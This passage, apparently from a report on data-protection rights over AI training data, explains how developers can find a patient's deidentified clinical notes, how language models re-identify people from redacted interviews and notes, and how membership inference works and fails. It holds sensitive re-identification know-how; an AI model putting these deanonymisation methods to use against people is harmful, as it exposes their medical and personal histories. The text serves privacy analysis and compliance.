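If the patient's notes are still personal data, whoever holds them has to find all 40 among the notes of 1,000,000 patients and be sure that they are hers. The hospital can use its care records to do this, but the outside developer has only the deidentified notes and whatever the patient sends it. The CNIL advises developers to tell people in advance which details would help to locate their data. Few people would think to send an old username, which can be more useful than a passport.

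### Codes and usernames

The easiest search uses the linking key. A clerk looks up the patient's name, reads off her code and pulls every note that carries it. This takes seconds and normally finds all 40. It fails if the hospital destroyed the key or stripped the codes from the notes. It can also miss notes if the hospital mistakenly opened two files for her, each with its own code. And it misses what other patients' notes say about her. For example, her husband's psychiatric notes may describe her drinking, but they carry his code.

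The developer has the codes but not the key that links them to patients, so someone has to tell it which code belongs to the patient making the request. She won't know her code, but the hospital could look it up and pass it on.

In text copied from the web, a developer can also find a person's records by username, which the CNIL accepts as identifying information. If the developer kept usernames in the data, a search for one finds everything the person posted under that name. It doesn't find replies that quote or describe the person, and it may return posts by a stranger who uses the same name on another site. The CNIL also tells developers who scrape the web to keep the address of each page. Someone who knows that a page mentions them can then supply its address, though the developer will miss copies of the same text on other sites.

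### Describing oneself

A person without a code can instead supply details that may identify her record. *Exercising data subjects rights*, guidance from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, gives the example of a model that predicts purchases. The training records contain no names, but a customer's list of her recent purchases may match only one of them.

How well a developer can find a patient's records from her description depends on how many other patients share that description. Suppose a training set contains notes on 1,000,000 patients and keeps each patient's sex, year of birth and postcode area. If the patients are spread evenly over both sexes, 90 birth years and 100 postcode areas, there are 2 × 90 × 100 = 18,000 combinations, with about 56 patients in each. From the description alone, the developer can't tell which of the 56 is the right patient. If the notes also give the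 week of admission within a single year, there are 18,000 × 52 = 936,000 combinations, with about one patient in each.

If every combination were equally likely and patients fell into them at random, an average of one patient per combination would leave only about 34 percent of patients with a combination to themselves. There are 1,326 ways to choose two weeks from a year, so if every patient had been admitted twice, there would be nearly 24 million combinations, and about 96 percent of patients would have one to themselves. Real patients are not spread evenly, so a man of 89 in a small postcode area is easier to find than a woman of 30 in a large one.

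Anyone else who knows these details can narrow the search as far as the developer can. The patient's neighbours know her sex, her rough age, her address and probably the week the ambulance came. If the hospital removes the admission weeks to protect her from the neighbours, the developer again has 56 candidates. In a dataset that meets the EDPB's No Record Isolation criterion, no one can single out a requester's record from attributes alone.

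A few details can be enough to identify some patients. The name of the specialist centre, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child in a cancer unit, even after the hospital has removed every identifier on HIPAA's list, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026).

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a way to measure re-identification risk for each document before release. A language model extracts clues from a deidentified case summary and ranks the people it might describe, and the procedure produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen probability. If the shortlist has only three people, the hospital withholds the summary or redacts more. The paper compares the risk to the threshold that Ontario's privacy commissioner uses for re-identification, which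 is 0.09, or about one in eleven. The group of 56 patients gives a risk of 1 in 56, under 2 percent, so it would pass easily, but the developer would have no way to answer the patient's request.

### Searching for text the person supplies

The patient's best evidence is the original notes from the records office, because the developer can search its training set for the same wording. Deidentification usually changes only a few words on a page, so long passages stay the same.

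*Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) reports that 93 percent of the distinct eight-word phrases in 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights occurred in only one document. Lison and Anderson treat this as a danger because anyone who has the original collection can trace a deidentified document back to its source. A hospital answering an access or erasure request wants to make the same link between a patient's original notes and their deidentified copies. Its notes are probably less distinctive than court judgments because doctors reuse stock phrases, but a few unusual sentences per note are enough to match them.

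Ordinary rewording doesn't reliably prevent this kind of search. When Lison and Anderson had a language model rewrite whole documents, it broke only 40 to 50 percent of the direct links. Their own method, which lists the rare phrases and makes the model change each one, broke far more, although they warn that someone could still match the documents by meaning. A hospital that adopted this method would protect its patients better but lose its most dependable way of finding their notes in the training set.

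A phrase search through a large training set needs an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) builds one by sorting every position in the text by the words that follow it. All the places where "fell off a ladder" occurs are then next to each other, and the program finds them much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It returns the number of occurrences, their positions and the documents that contain them, which is what a holder needs for both access and deletion. The index takes 7 bytes per token, so if the hospital's notes came to 5 billion tokens, their index would take 35 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. One machine built the index for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, and counting a phrase in it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

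*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same index but starts from a model's answer. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each, with the surrounding text. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. If the hospital's model produced a paragraph about a beekeeper, staff could use a tool like this to look for the notes it came from, though a match wouldn't prove that the model learned the paragraph from that document. The developers warn that the tool can make personal information in the training data easier to find, so a hospital could not offer it to the public.

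*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) reveals much less. It cuts the training text into consecutive pieces of 50 characters and stores only a scrambled trace of each piece in a compact table called a Bloom filter. To test a passage, the program checks every run of 50 characters in it against the table. Each check returns only yes or no, without identifying the document or position, so a developer could not use it to find records to delete. About one check in a thousand gives a false yes, though several matches in a row are very unlikely to be accidental. The test can miss a passage shorter than 99 characters because the passage may not contain a whole stored piece. The table for the Pile, a large public training set, takes 27 gigabytes, about 3 percent of the size of the text.

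The patient could download the table and test her notes on her own computer without sending them to the developer. But a neighbour who correctly guessed a whole sentence of a note could also use the table to confirm the guess.

The main obstacle to exact search is that hospitals replace names, dates and places with invented ones, and each replacement breaks the matching text into shorter pieces. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports the same effect in computer code whose variable names had changed. OLMoTrace, an exact-search tool, did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points below a rival method's. A developer should therefore search for many short phrases from between the replaced details and count how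 many lead to the same record.

The CNIL also lets people supply an image or a recording. A byte-by-byte comparison won't match a photograph that the developer has resized or compressed, so the developer has to compare what the pictures look like. Blurring the faces removes the most useful detail for that comparison.

### Searching by similarity

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extends phrase search to tolerate substituted, added and missing words, and it searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It would still match a person's records despite most of the invented names used to deidentify them. But it also treats related words as near matches, so it could return another patient's records. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62, where 1 is identical. In clinical notes, "left hip" and "right hip" may refer to different patients.

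Searching by topic is even less exact. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) used a language model to add synonyms and related terms to a query before passing it to infini-gram. On 301 test questions, the best model's expanded queries could reach 85 percent of the relevant documents, up from 70 percent with the original key terms. But they also returned an average of 3.8 million documents per question, and when the system narrowed these to the top 1,000, only 39 percent of the relevant ones remained. That is acceptable for someone researching a topic, but not for a hospital that has to delete all of a patient's notes.

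The remaining approach compares whole records. A model turns each person's text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. The developer converts the patient's description in the same way and looks for the records with the most similar embeddings. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this approach in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links from the accounts. When the system guessed only if it was confident enough to be right 99 percent of the time, embeddings alone found 4.4 percent of the people. When language models also read the 100 closest candidates and checked the best one, the share rose to 45.1 percent.

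Similarity search works best for producing a shortlist that a more careful method can check. Even then, the stronger method missed more than half the people.

### How well language models re-identify people

Re-identification experiments show how far a data holder without a key, or an attacker, could get in linking records to people. The most relevant ones use clinical notes. *DIRI* (Morris, 2024) used a language model to match redacted notes from Weill Cornell Medicine to their patients. Even after the most effective of three masking tools had removed every identifier the researchers had marked, the model identified the patients in 9 percent of the notes.

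Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, another New York hospital. They removed identifiers with a standard tool and trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and type of insurance. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7 percent of the time. They then picked a random patient from everyone in the patient database who matched the predictions. At best, this found the right patient 0.34 percent of the time, compared with 0.0091 percent for a method that guessed the most common value of each fact.

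That is about 1 patient in 300. The experiment assumes that the attacker has the full patient list, which is unrealistic for most attackers but true of the hospital. The figure is low partly because the researchers used only six coarse facts and did not try to match wording or rare events. It is a poor guide to what the hospital could do with the original notes.

Other experiments use Anthropic's interviews with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the interviews in December 2025 after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 scientists who mentioned published work and had a model with web search look for it. The model found the publication for 6 of them, in about four minutes and for less than $0.50 each. Anthropic replied that participants had consented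 to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, with no answer for the other 22. They also gave it summaries, with direct identifiers removed, of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. It named 226 correctly, and 90 percent of its guesses were right. These users had made no effort to hide, so the test probably overstates the risk to people who do.

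In *AgentDoxx*, the newest work, Wen and Li (2026) ran a similar attack on all 1,250 interviews. They accepted a match only if the model named the same person in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4 percent of the interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches, so Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews with known answers, using public facts about real people who had taken questions on Reddit. The best five of 15 setups named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of these interviews. Without web search, three models still named the right person in 15 to 28 percent of them, using what they had learned in training.

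Wen and Li then tested the usual defence of masking names, places and organisations. They masked 143 interviews whose subject at least one model had already identified, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 percent of them. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, roughly halving the models' average accuracy, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

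The patient is harder to identify than most of Wen and Li's subjects. About half of those subjects were journalists, filmmakers, executives or professors, and professors, whose work is easy to find online, were the easiest to identify. Few patients publish anything about a ladder accident, but someone who already knows about this patient's accident would not need a model to identify the patient.

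These results also weaken a developer's claim that it cannot identify a patient who writes to it with a few personal details. One objection is that such a search is intrusive, because a model would have to read thousands of other patients' notes to check whether each one describes her. The CNIL says the need to answer requests cannot justify overly intrusive methods. The developer should start with a phrase search using her own notes, which avoids this problem because it returns only records that already contain her text.

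### Returning the wrong person's records

An error does much more harm when someone asks for a copy of her records than when she asks for deletion. If the developer randomly picks one of the 56 patients who share her sex, birth year and postcode area and sends her that patient's notes, it will almost certainly disclose a stranger's medical history. Even if the developer also matched on the week of admission, a random pick would be right only about 61 percent of the time, averaged over all the patients, so nearly four in ten people would receive somebody else's notes.

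For deletion, the developer could remove all 56 patients' notes without learning which patient was her. They make up 0.0056 percent of the patients, so removing them would hardly affect a general model. This would still fail if her notes recorded an old address, and removing everyone who shares a rare diagnosis could make a model worse for patients with that diagnosis. But it is an option for a holder that can narrow the search to a small group and not to one person.

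The error rate also depends on how many of the people who write in are in the data at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of requesters who are in the data. The share of matches that are correct is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + π · FMR + (1 − π) · FPIR)

TPR is the chance of correctly matching someone who is in the data, FMR is the chance of matching that person to the wrong record, and FPIR is the chance of matching someone who isn't in the data at all. Suppose these are 50, 1 and 2 percent. If nine in ten requesters are in the data, about 98 percent of matches are correct. If only one in ten is, about 72 percent are correct with the same software. The hospital's former patients know they were patients, so most people who send it requests will probably be in its data. A developer that trained on a sample of the web will hear from many people who are not in the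 sample, so it should demand stronger evidence before releasing anything.

Models that re-identify people also sometimes name the wrong person. In Wen and Li's tests, the right person sometimes appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer. In 82 percent of those cases, it named a specific person who was not the interviewee. Setting the software to answer only when it is highly confident helps. The six best setups with web search were right 89 to 97 percent of the time when they were highly confident. Even 97 percent accuracy is too low for releasing psychiatric notes without a further check.

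### Checking identity without names

Finding the right record is a separate task from confirming that the person asking is its subject. Under PANELFIT, developers should take reasonable measures to verify identity before they respond, and the GDPR lets a controller ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. But a passport is of little use if the developer has no names to compare it with. TfL had the same problem with phones.

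The most reliable way to find a patient's records is through an organisation that can identify her. The hospital's records office can check her passport, look up her code and send the code to the developer without revealing her name.

If the hospital doesn't help, the developer can ask her about facts in the record that her letter left out, such as the month of her second admission. A former husband could probably answer that, so the questions should cover things that only the patient would remember. For text posted under a username, the developer can ask her to post a short phrase from the account to show that she controls it.

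The developer can also limit what it sends. If it returns only the copy that matches a submitted note, along with its labels, an impostor learns little that he didn't already know, though the labels may be sensitive. But her notes share a code, and if the developer used it to return the rest, someone who had found one of her discharge letters could send it in and receive the other 39 notes. The developer should therefore return only the notes she has supplied until she proves who she is.

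### Organisations that cut the link and kept the data

In its 2025 privacy notice, Google told users of its Gemini chatbot that people review some of their chats after Google disconnects them from the users' accounts. Deleting one's Gemini history did not delete the reviewed copies, which Google could keep for up to three years. A user who wants to access or erase these copies cannot find them through her account. Searching for the wording of a chat would probably still find it, but she would need a saved copy to search from. Someone worried about privacy is likely to have deleted her history first, including the text that would have been most useful for the search.

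The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. In November 2025, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million deidentified chats, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

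Deidentifying the chats protects users from the publishers' lawyers and experts, but it also means the publishers cannot find and remove a user's chats by name if she asks. She may still be recognisable from what she typed, as the interview experiments suggest. In that case, her main safeguard is the court's restrictions on who may read the sample.

UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, gives each research project its own set of participant codes and keeps the table that connects the codes to people. When a volunteer withdraws and wants no further use of her data, staff look up her codes and send them to the projects concerned. The researchers must then remove her records, and they never learn her name. UK Biobank can't remove her data from finished analyses, and it relies on researchers to delete her records from their copies.

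## Telling a person whether the model was trained on their data

If the hospital finds the patient's 40 notes in its training set, it can tell her, without examining the model, that the model was trained on them. It only needs a record of which version of the data was used in each training run, because developers filter their data late and a note on the server may never have reached the model. A developer can't check this way if it has deleted the training set, bought the finished model from someone else, or failed to work out which code is hers. It can then only examine the model's weights to find out whether her notes were used.

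### What an answer about the weights can contain

The developer could tell her whether her notes were in the training set. It could also send her examples of what the model writes about her. If it can do neither, it can only explain what it doesn't know.

According to the CNIL, a controller that still has the training data can confirm to a person that it used her data, and add that the model may have memorised it. A controller that has identified her and verified that the model stored her data must tell her so. If she asked for a copy and the controller can't identify all of her data in the model, it should send her the results of its investigation, including examples of outputs that contain her data. If the controller could neither verify nor rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling her that the model may have memorised training data about her.

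That last statement is true of almost any patient and any model, so she learns little from it. But it is more honest than saying "we hold nothing about you", which a developer with only the weights can rarely know. If the GDPR applies to the model, she can also ask for facts the developer can give without testing the model, such as who received it, how long the developer will keep it and where it came from.

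The developer has to check her identity before giving any of these answers, because a yes can itself reveal a diagnosis, as with the addiction clinic's notes.

### Querying the model with the patient's details

For generative models, the CNIL recommends an internal procedure for querying the model, for example with a list of carefully chosen prompts, to see what it may have memorised about the person. The prompts use details that the person supplies. To decide which details to ask for, the developer can check its training data for the kinds of information the model is likely to have memorised. In clinical notes, the passages most likely to be memorised are those that doctors paste from one visit to the next.

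In the patient's case, staff could give the model the opening lines of one of her notes, have it continue the text many times, and compare the continuations with the rest of the note. They could then repeat this, giving the model only her circumstances, such as her age, the bees and the ladder.

The results of such a test depend heavily on how much the person asking already knows. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 American family-practice patients, with the names left in. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients. When the prompt gave only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, the model copied almost nothing from the patient's notes. When the prompt gave what an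 appointment reminder shows (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), 95.9 percent of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real ones. On average, the copied text came from 2.81 different notes.

The model also disclosed diagnoses. With the appointment details, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To check that the model wasn't inferring the diagnoses from age and sex, the researchers compared patients in the training notes with similar patients who weren't in them.

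The hospital's model would probably leak less, because the prompts that worked best contained names and exact dates that deidentification removes, but Ronaghi and colleagues didn't test a deidentified version. They also found that 36 percent of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and this does apply to the hospital. Staff who see the model complete one of these lists have not found the patient's data. If they still have the training set, they should search all of it for the copied passage and discount anything that also appears in other patients' notes.

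An output can also be right about a patient without coming from her notes. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) examines a model trained on deidentified hospital records, which use codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. When prompted with the record of a 48-year-old discharged from an emergency department after a history of falls, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of its continuations.

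Staff could check whether a prediction relies on a patient's own record by changing a personal detail in the prompt, such as the age, and running it again. If the prediction stays the same for people of similar ages, the model is probably applying a general pattern. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorised one person's record. The test takes minutes, and the result also helps settle whether the provider or the user is responsible for the output.

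If the queries produce nothing, that is weak evidence that her notes were absent. Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from commercial systems in 2023, and Cooper and colleagues recovered pieces of copyrighted books from downloadable models in 2025. But unlike most clinical notes, popular books appear on the web many times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined the 1,000 texts that a membership test rated most likely to be training examples of a model with 140 million weights. Of these, 713 were training examples, but the researchers could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

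### How membership inference works

Membership inference measures how well the model predicts a text, so it can detect traces that never appear in the model's output. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced it for classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), including classifiers they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their test datasets was a set of hospital discharge records. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues published the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which is still one of the strongest.

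To test one of the patient's notes, the developer first runs it through the model and records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted each token, averaged over the note. A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the note, but it may only mean that the note is easy to predict, as a routine discharge letter full of stock phrases would be.

To separate the two explanations, the developer trains comparison models with the same design on random halves of a large pool of similar text, so that roughly half of the models train on the note. It then measures the note's loss under each model. This gives an estimated range of losses for models trained with the note and another for models trained without it.

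The test is the ratio between the two likelihoods. If s is the note's loss under the real model, then

Λ = p(s | trained with the note) / p(s | trained without the note)

Suppose the loss on the note averages 2.0 in the models trained on it and 2.1 in those that were not, and in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the real model's loss is 1.95, Λ is about 2.7. A loss of 1.95 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the note than if it did not, which is only weak evidence that it did.

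Finally, the developer picks a threshold for Λ above which it will tell a person that their data was used. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the true positive rate. Training with a strong differential privacy guarantee would keep the two rates close together for any test. AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it can be fairly high even when a threshold strict enough to use identifies hardly any of the people whose data was in the training set.

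### Results on language models

Training even one comparison model is expensive, so most tests on language models have used the loss or some variation on it instead. Several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8. Many had used texts from before the model's cutoff date as members and newer texts as non-members, so the two groups differed in more than membership. For example, an article about an event in 2023 is clearly a non-member for a model finished in 2022. In 2024, Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could beat the best published tests on such benchmarks without using the model at all. Duan and colleagues reported the same year that most tests did little better than guessing when members and non-members came from the same source. Newer benchmarks such as *CheckMIABench* (2026) use models whose training data is public.

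These results left open whether the tests were too weak or the models kept too little trace of individual texts. Hayes and colleagues addressed this by running LiRA at a much larger scale, with 128 comparison models for each attack and more than 4,000 models in all. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights and were trained on C4, a large collection of web text. When each text appeared once in training, as is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size. The model with 85 million weights was the easiest to attack, and the model with about a billion was among the hardest, with an AUC of 0.553.

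Repeating the training data made more difference. On a model with 44 million weights, the test had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. For many texts in the training data, the test had close to a 50 percent chance of flagging them correctly, and the result could change with the random order of training. This makes an answer to an access request hard to defend if it relies on the test.

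In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and the order in which the model saw it. They reran the 50-billion-token middle stage of its training with 7,814 documents inserted. They had chosen each document at random from a pair of similar ones and held out the other. The institute's own run, identical except where the inserted documents replaced the original text, served as the model trained without them. This comes close to the ideal comparison, and no outsider could make it for a commercial model.

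In 4,832 pairs, the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Training on it raised its predicted likelihood more than that of its held-out partner in 85.4 percent of these pairs, so even one appearance can leave a trace. But the test's AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1 percent it identified only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. A refined version, which allows for the noise in each document's score, identified 8.8 percent. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the original test identified 0.19 percent and the refined version 2.94 percent. Without a comparison model, no test had an AUC above 0.566.

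When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of text, the basic test detected 52 percent of short posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. Papers were easier to detect when they were repeated. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the test detected 6 percent of papers that appeared once, 14 percent of those that appeared twice, 41 percent at four copies and 79 percent at eight. These repetition figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, but they suggest that a medical history that doctors pasted into eight notes is much easier to detect than a single entry about a ladder.

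Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the full training process that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, and 89 percent of the average effect remained. This experiment and the one by Hayes and colleagues used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and repeating either at that scale would be extremely expensive.

### One note or all of a patient's notes

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) distinguishes tests on a single sample from user inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a collection of texts from one person. User inference fits the patient's request better, since she is asking about herself and has 40 notes. It is also statistically much easier, because the noise in individual scores averages out over many notes.

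Banaei and colleagues measured how much easier. The average difference between an inserted document and its partner was 0.0221 and its standard deviation was 0.0309, which gives a ratio d of about 0.71. For a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and catches a real case 80 percent of the time, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

The two numbers in the bracket are the standard normal values for those error rates. With d = 0.71, the formula gives 13 pairs. If the tester doesn't have the exact comparison model and trains one on the same data in a different order, d falls to 0.68 and the number of pairs rises only to 14. If the tester can only compare against an earlier published version of the model, the test needs 87 pairs.

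A false alarm rate of 5 percent is too high for telling people that a company used their medical records. Replacing 1.645 with 3.09 lowers the rate to 0.1 percent, and the formula then gives about 31 pairs. The patient has 40 notes, so in theory the developer could give her a fairly reliable answer, even though it could tell her almost nothing about any single note.

In practice, the patient may not get a reliable answer, because the test requires a closely similar note that the model never saw for each of her notes. Banaei and colleagues found that inserting documents into the training data also made the model better at predicting unseen documents of the same kind. For scientific papers, this effect (0.0421) was larger than the effect of training on the paper itself (0.0232). When they tested 13 papers that they had not inserted, using Stack Exchange posts as the comparison, the test wrongly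 identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Testing more documents doesn't correct this kind of error. If the developer compared the patient's cancer notes with unseen notes from a skin clinic, it could wrongly tell her that the model had trained on her notes because the model had trained on other cancer patients' notes.

Her notes are also less independent than the documents in the experiment. The same doctors wrote many of them and copied from one to the next, so 40 notes carry less evidence than 40 unrelated documents would. However, the repeated passages leave a stronger trace. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. If a test flags a note that was not in the training data because it resembles another of her notes that was, the test is wrong about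 that note but still right that the model was trained on her data.

### Whether removing names makes membership harder to detect

Membership inference scores the whole text rather than depending on names, and deidentification leaves most of the text unchanged. The evidence suggests that removing names provides little protection against membership inference.

Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, further trained BERT-type models, which learn by filling in masked words, on hospital discharge summaries. They found that memorised identifying details can reveal whose records were in the training data, and that pseudonymisation alone does not stop a model from memorising indirect identifiers, such as an unusual word in one patient's notes. Vakili and Dalianis had earlier found that their membership test worked about equally well on real and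 pseudonymised text, and concluded that such tests are a poor way to measure what pseudonymisation achieves. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, reply that the same result shows that pseudonymisation does not protect against membership tests. Both readings are reasonable, since removing a name protects against someone who finds a note and wants to know whose it is, and a person running a membership test already knows whose it is.

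Sarkar and colleagues trained a diagnosis-coding classifier on 8,066 deidentified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of American intensive-care records, then ran their own attack on it. The attack's AUC was 0.79, and its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 47 percentage points. With half as many summaries, each cut to 1,500 tokens, the AUC was still 0.74. These figures are higher than those for language models, probably in part because a classifier trained on a few thousand documents fits them more closely than a language model fits billions of words. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* reports an AUC of 0.71 for a deliberately similar case, a classifier that had overfitted its cancer notes, though those notes were identifiable.

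By contrast, Tonekaboni and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between members and non-members in 10,000 deidentified patient records from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the same collection. But their test used no comparison models, and tests of that kind also failed on OLMo 2, even though a stronger test found a clear trace of membership there. Their result therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.

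Boutet and colleagues propose protecting unusual words as well as names. Their method lists the words that appear in only one patient's records and never trains the model to predict them, although the model can still read them as context. In the hospital's notes, "beekeeper" might be on that list. They report better privacy than pseudonymisation with little loss of usefulness. The method would also make it harder for the hospital to tell the patient whether the model was trained on her notes.

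### What a positive result means

Suppose a developer has a test with a true positive rate of 5 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. This is somewhat better than anything Banaei and colleagues achieved for single documents with one threshold for all types of text. The developer uses the test to answer 10,000 people who ask whether the model was trained on their data. The probability that a positive result is correct depends on how many of them had data in the training set.

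| Requesters in the data | Members who test positive | Non-members who test positive | Chance that a positive is right | Chance of being in the data after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 of 1,000 | 9 of 9,000 | 85% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 of 100 | 9.9 of 9,900 | 34% | 0.95% |

If one in ten requesters had notes in the training data, the developer can tell someone with a positive result that it probably used her notes. If only one in a hundred did, about two out of three positive results from the same software are wrong. The developer usually doesn't know what share of requesters were in the data, though it is probably closer to one in ten if most requests come from a single hospital's patients.

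A negative result is almost useless in both cases. Of every 100 people whose data was used, 95 test negative, and a negative result lowers the probability that a requester's data was used only from 10 percent to 9.6 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. A developer that responded to negative results with letters saying "we did not use your data" would mislead nearly every requester whose data it had used.

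Published results tend to look better than this because researchers usually test on pools in which half the texts are members. Hayes and colleagues used such a pool, and 287 of their 1,000 most confident predictions were still wrong. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision drops substantially from near-perfect when members are a realistic minority and the models do not overfit. Banaei and colleagues calculated that if members made up 0.2 percent of the candidates, more than 99 percent of the documents their basic test flagged would be false alarms.

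### Whether a test can prove that a developer used someone's data

The calculation above assumes the false positive rate is known. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can know it for a commercial model. The false positive rate is the chance that the test would give a positive result if the developer had trained the model without the person's data. To measure it, someone would have to train the model without that data, preferably many times. Outsiders don't have the training set or the exact procedure, and could not afford the training if they did.

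Researchers substitute other texts that the model has never seen, but Zhang and colleagues object to each way of choosing them. Newer texts differ from older ones in topic and style. Choosing texts from just before and after the cutoff date reduces that difference, but it only works for data from those few weeks, and the developer may have collected the data from a given source long before the cutoff.

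Comparing how well a model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts can't show whether the model was trained on the published text, because the model may have learned about it from other texts written after publication. If J. K. Rowling had chosen the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne, a model that had never trained on the books would still predict "Harry Potter" better, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him.

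The objection about drafts is weaker for clinical notes, since people don't write public web pages about a patient's discharge letter. It still applies to some extent, because the same facts appear in referral letters and insurance claims, and the developer may have trained on those.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, accept that they cannot prove whether a single text was in the training data, and instead control errors over a whole list. Their method scores how much each candidate text looks like training data and compares that score with those of n texts known to be unseen. If r of the unseen texts score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is (1 + r)/(n + 1). A standard correction then selects a list on which the expected share of wrong entries stays below a chosen limit. On a model with 1.4 billion weights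 and a limit of 5 percent, the actual share was 4.94 percent.

A developer with hundreds of requests could use this to limit the share of people it wrongly tells that the model was trained on their data, though no recipient would know whether her own letter was wrong. The guarantee holds only if the unseen texts resemble the candidates that the model did not train on. Liu and colleagues suggest using texts from after the cutoff date, a practice that Zhang and colleagues reject. The 13 misidentified papers show that a poor match can cause serious errors.

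Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sound, including extraction and watermarks. Extraction is sound because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. If the hospital's model wrote out the paragraph about the beekeeper from a neutral prompt, she would need no further statistics. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the author adds to the text before releasing it.

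The remaining method is a canary, a random string that the owner adds to the text in advance. Suppose the owner picks it at random from 1,000 candidates. If the developer never trained on the text, the chosen string is no more likely to score best than any of the other 999, so the chance that it ranks first is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if the test counts a rank among the top k of N candidates as evidence of training, its false positive rate is at most k/N. The test doesn't require training another model. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) applies the same idea with invisible marks, comparing them with marks that nobody inserted. Neither method helps a patient whose notes were used for training without a mark. A separate mark for each patient would also act as a code linking her notes, and a careful hospital may have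 tried to remove such codes.

Zhang and colleagues' argument is mainly about outsiders trying to prove to a judge that a model was trained on particular data. A hospital that still has its training set and enough computing power can train a comparison model and estimate the false positive rate, as researchers do in the laboratory, but it can usually just search the training set for the patient's notes. The test is least reliable for those who most need it, such as the patient herself, a regulator or a developer that has deleted its data.

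### When the developer says it cannot identify her

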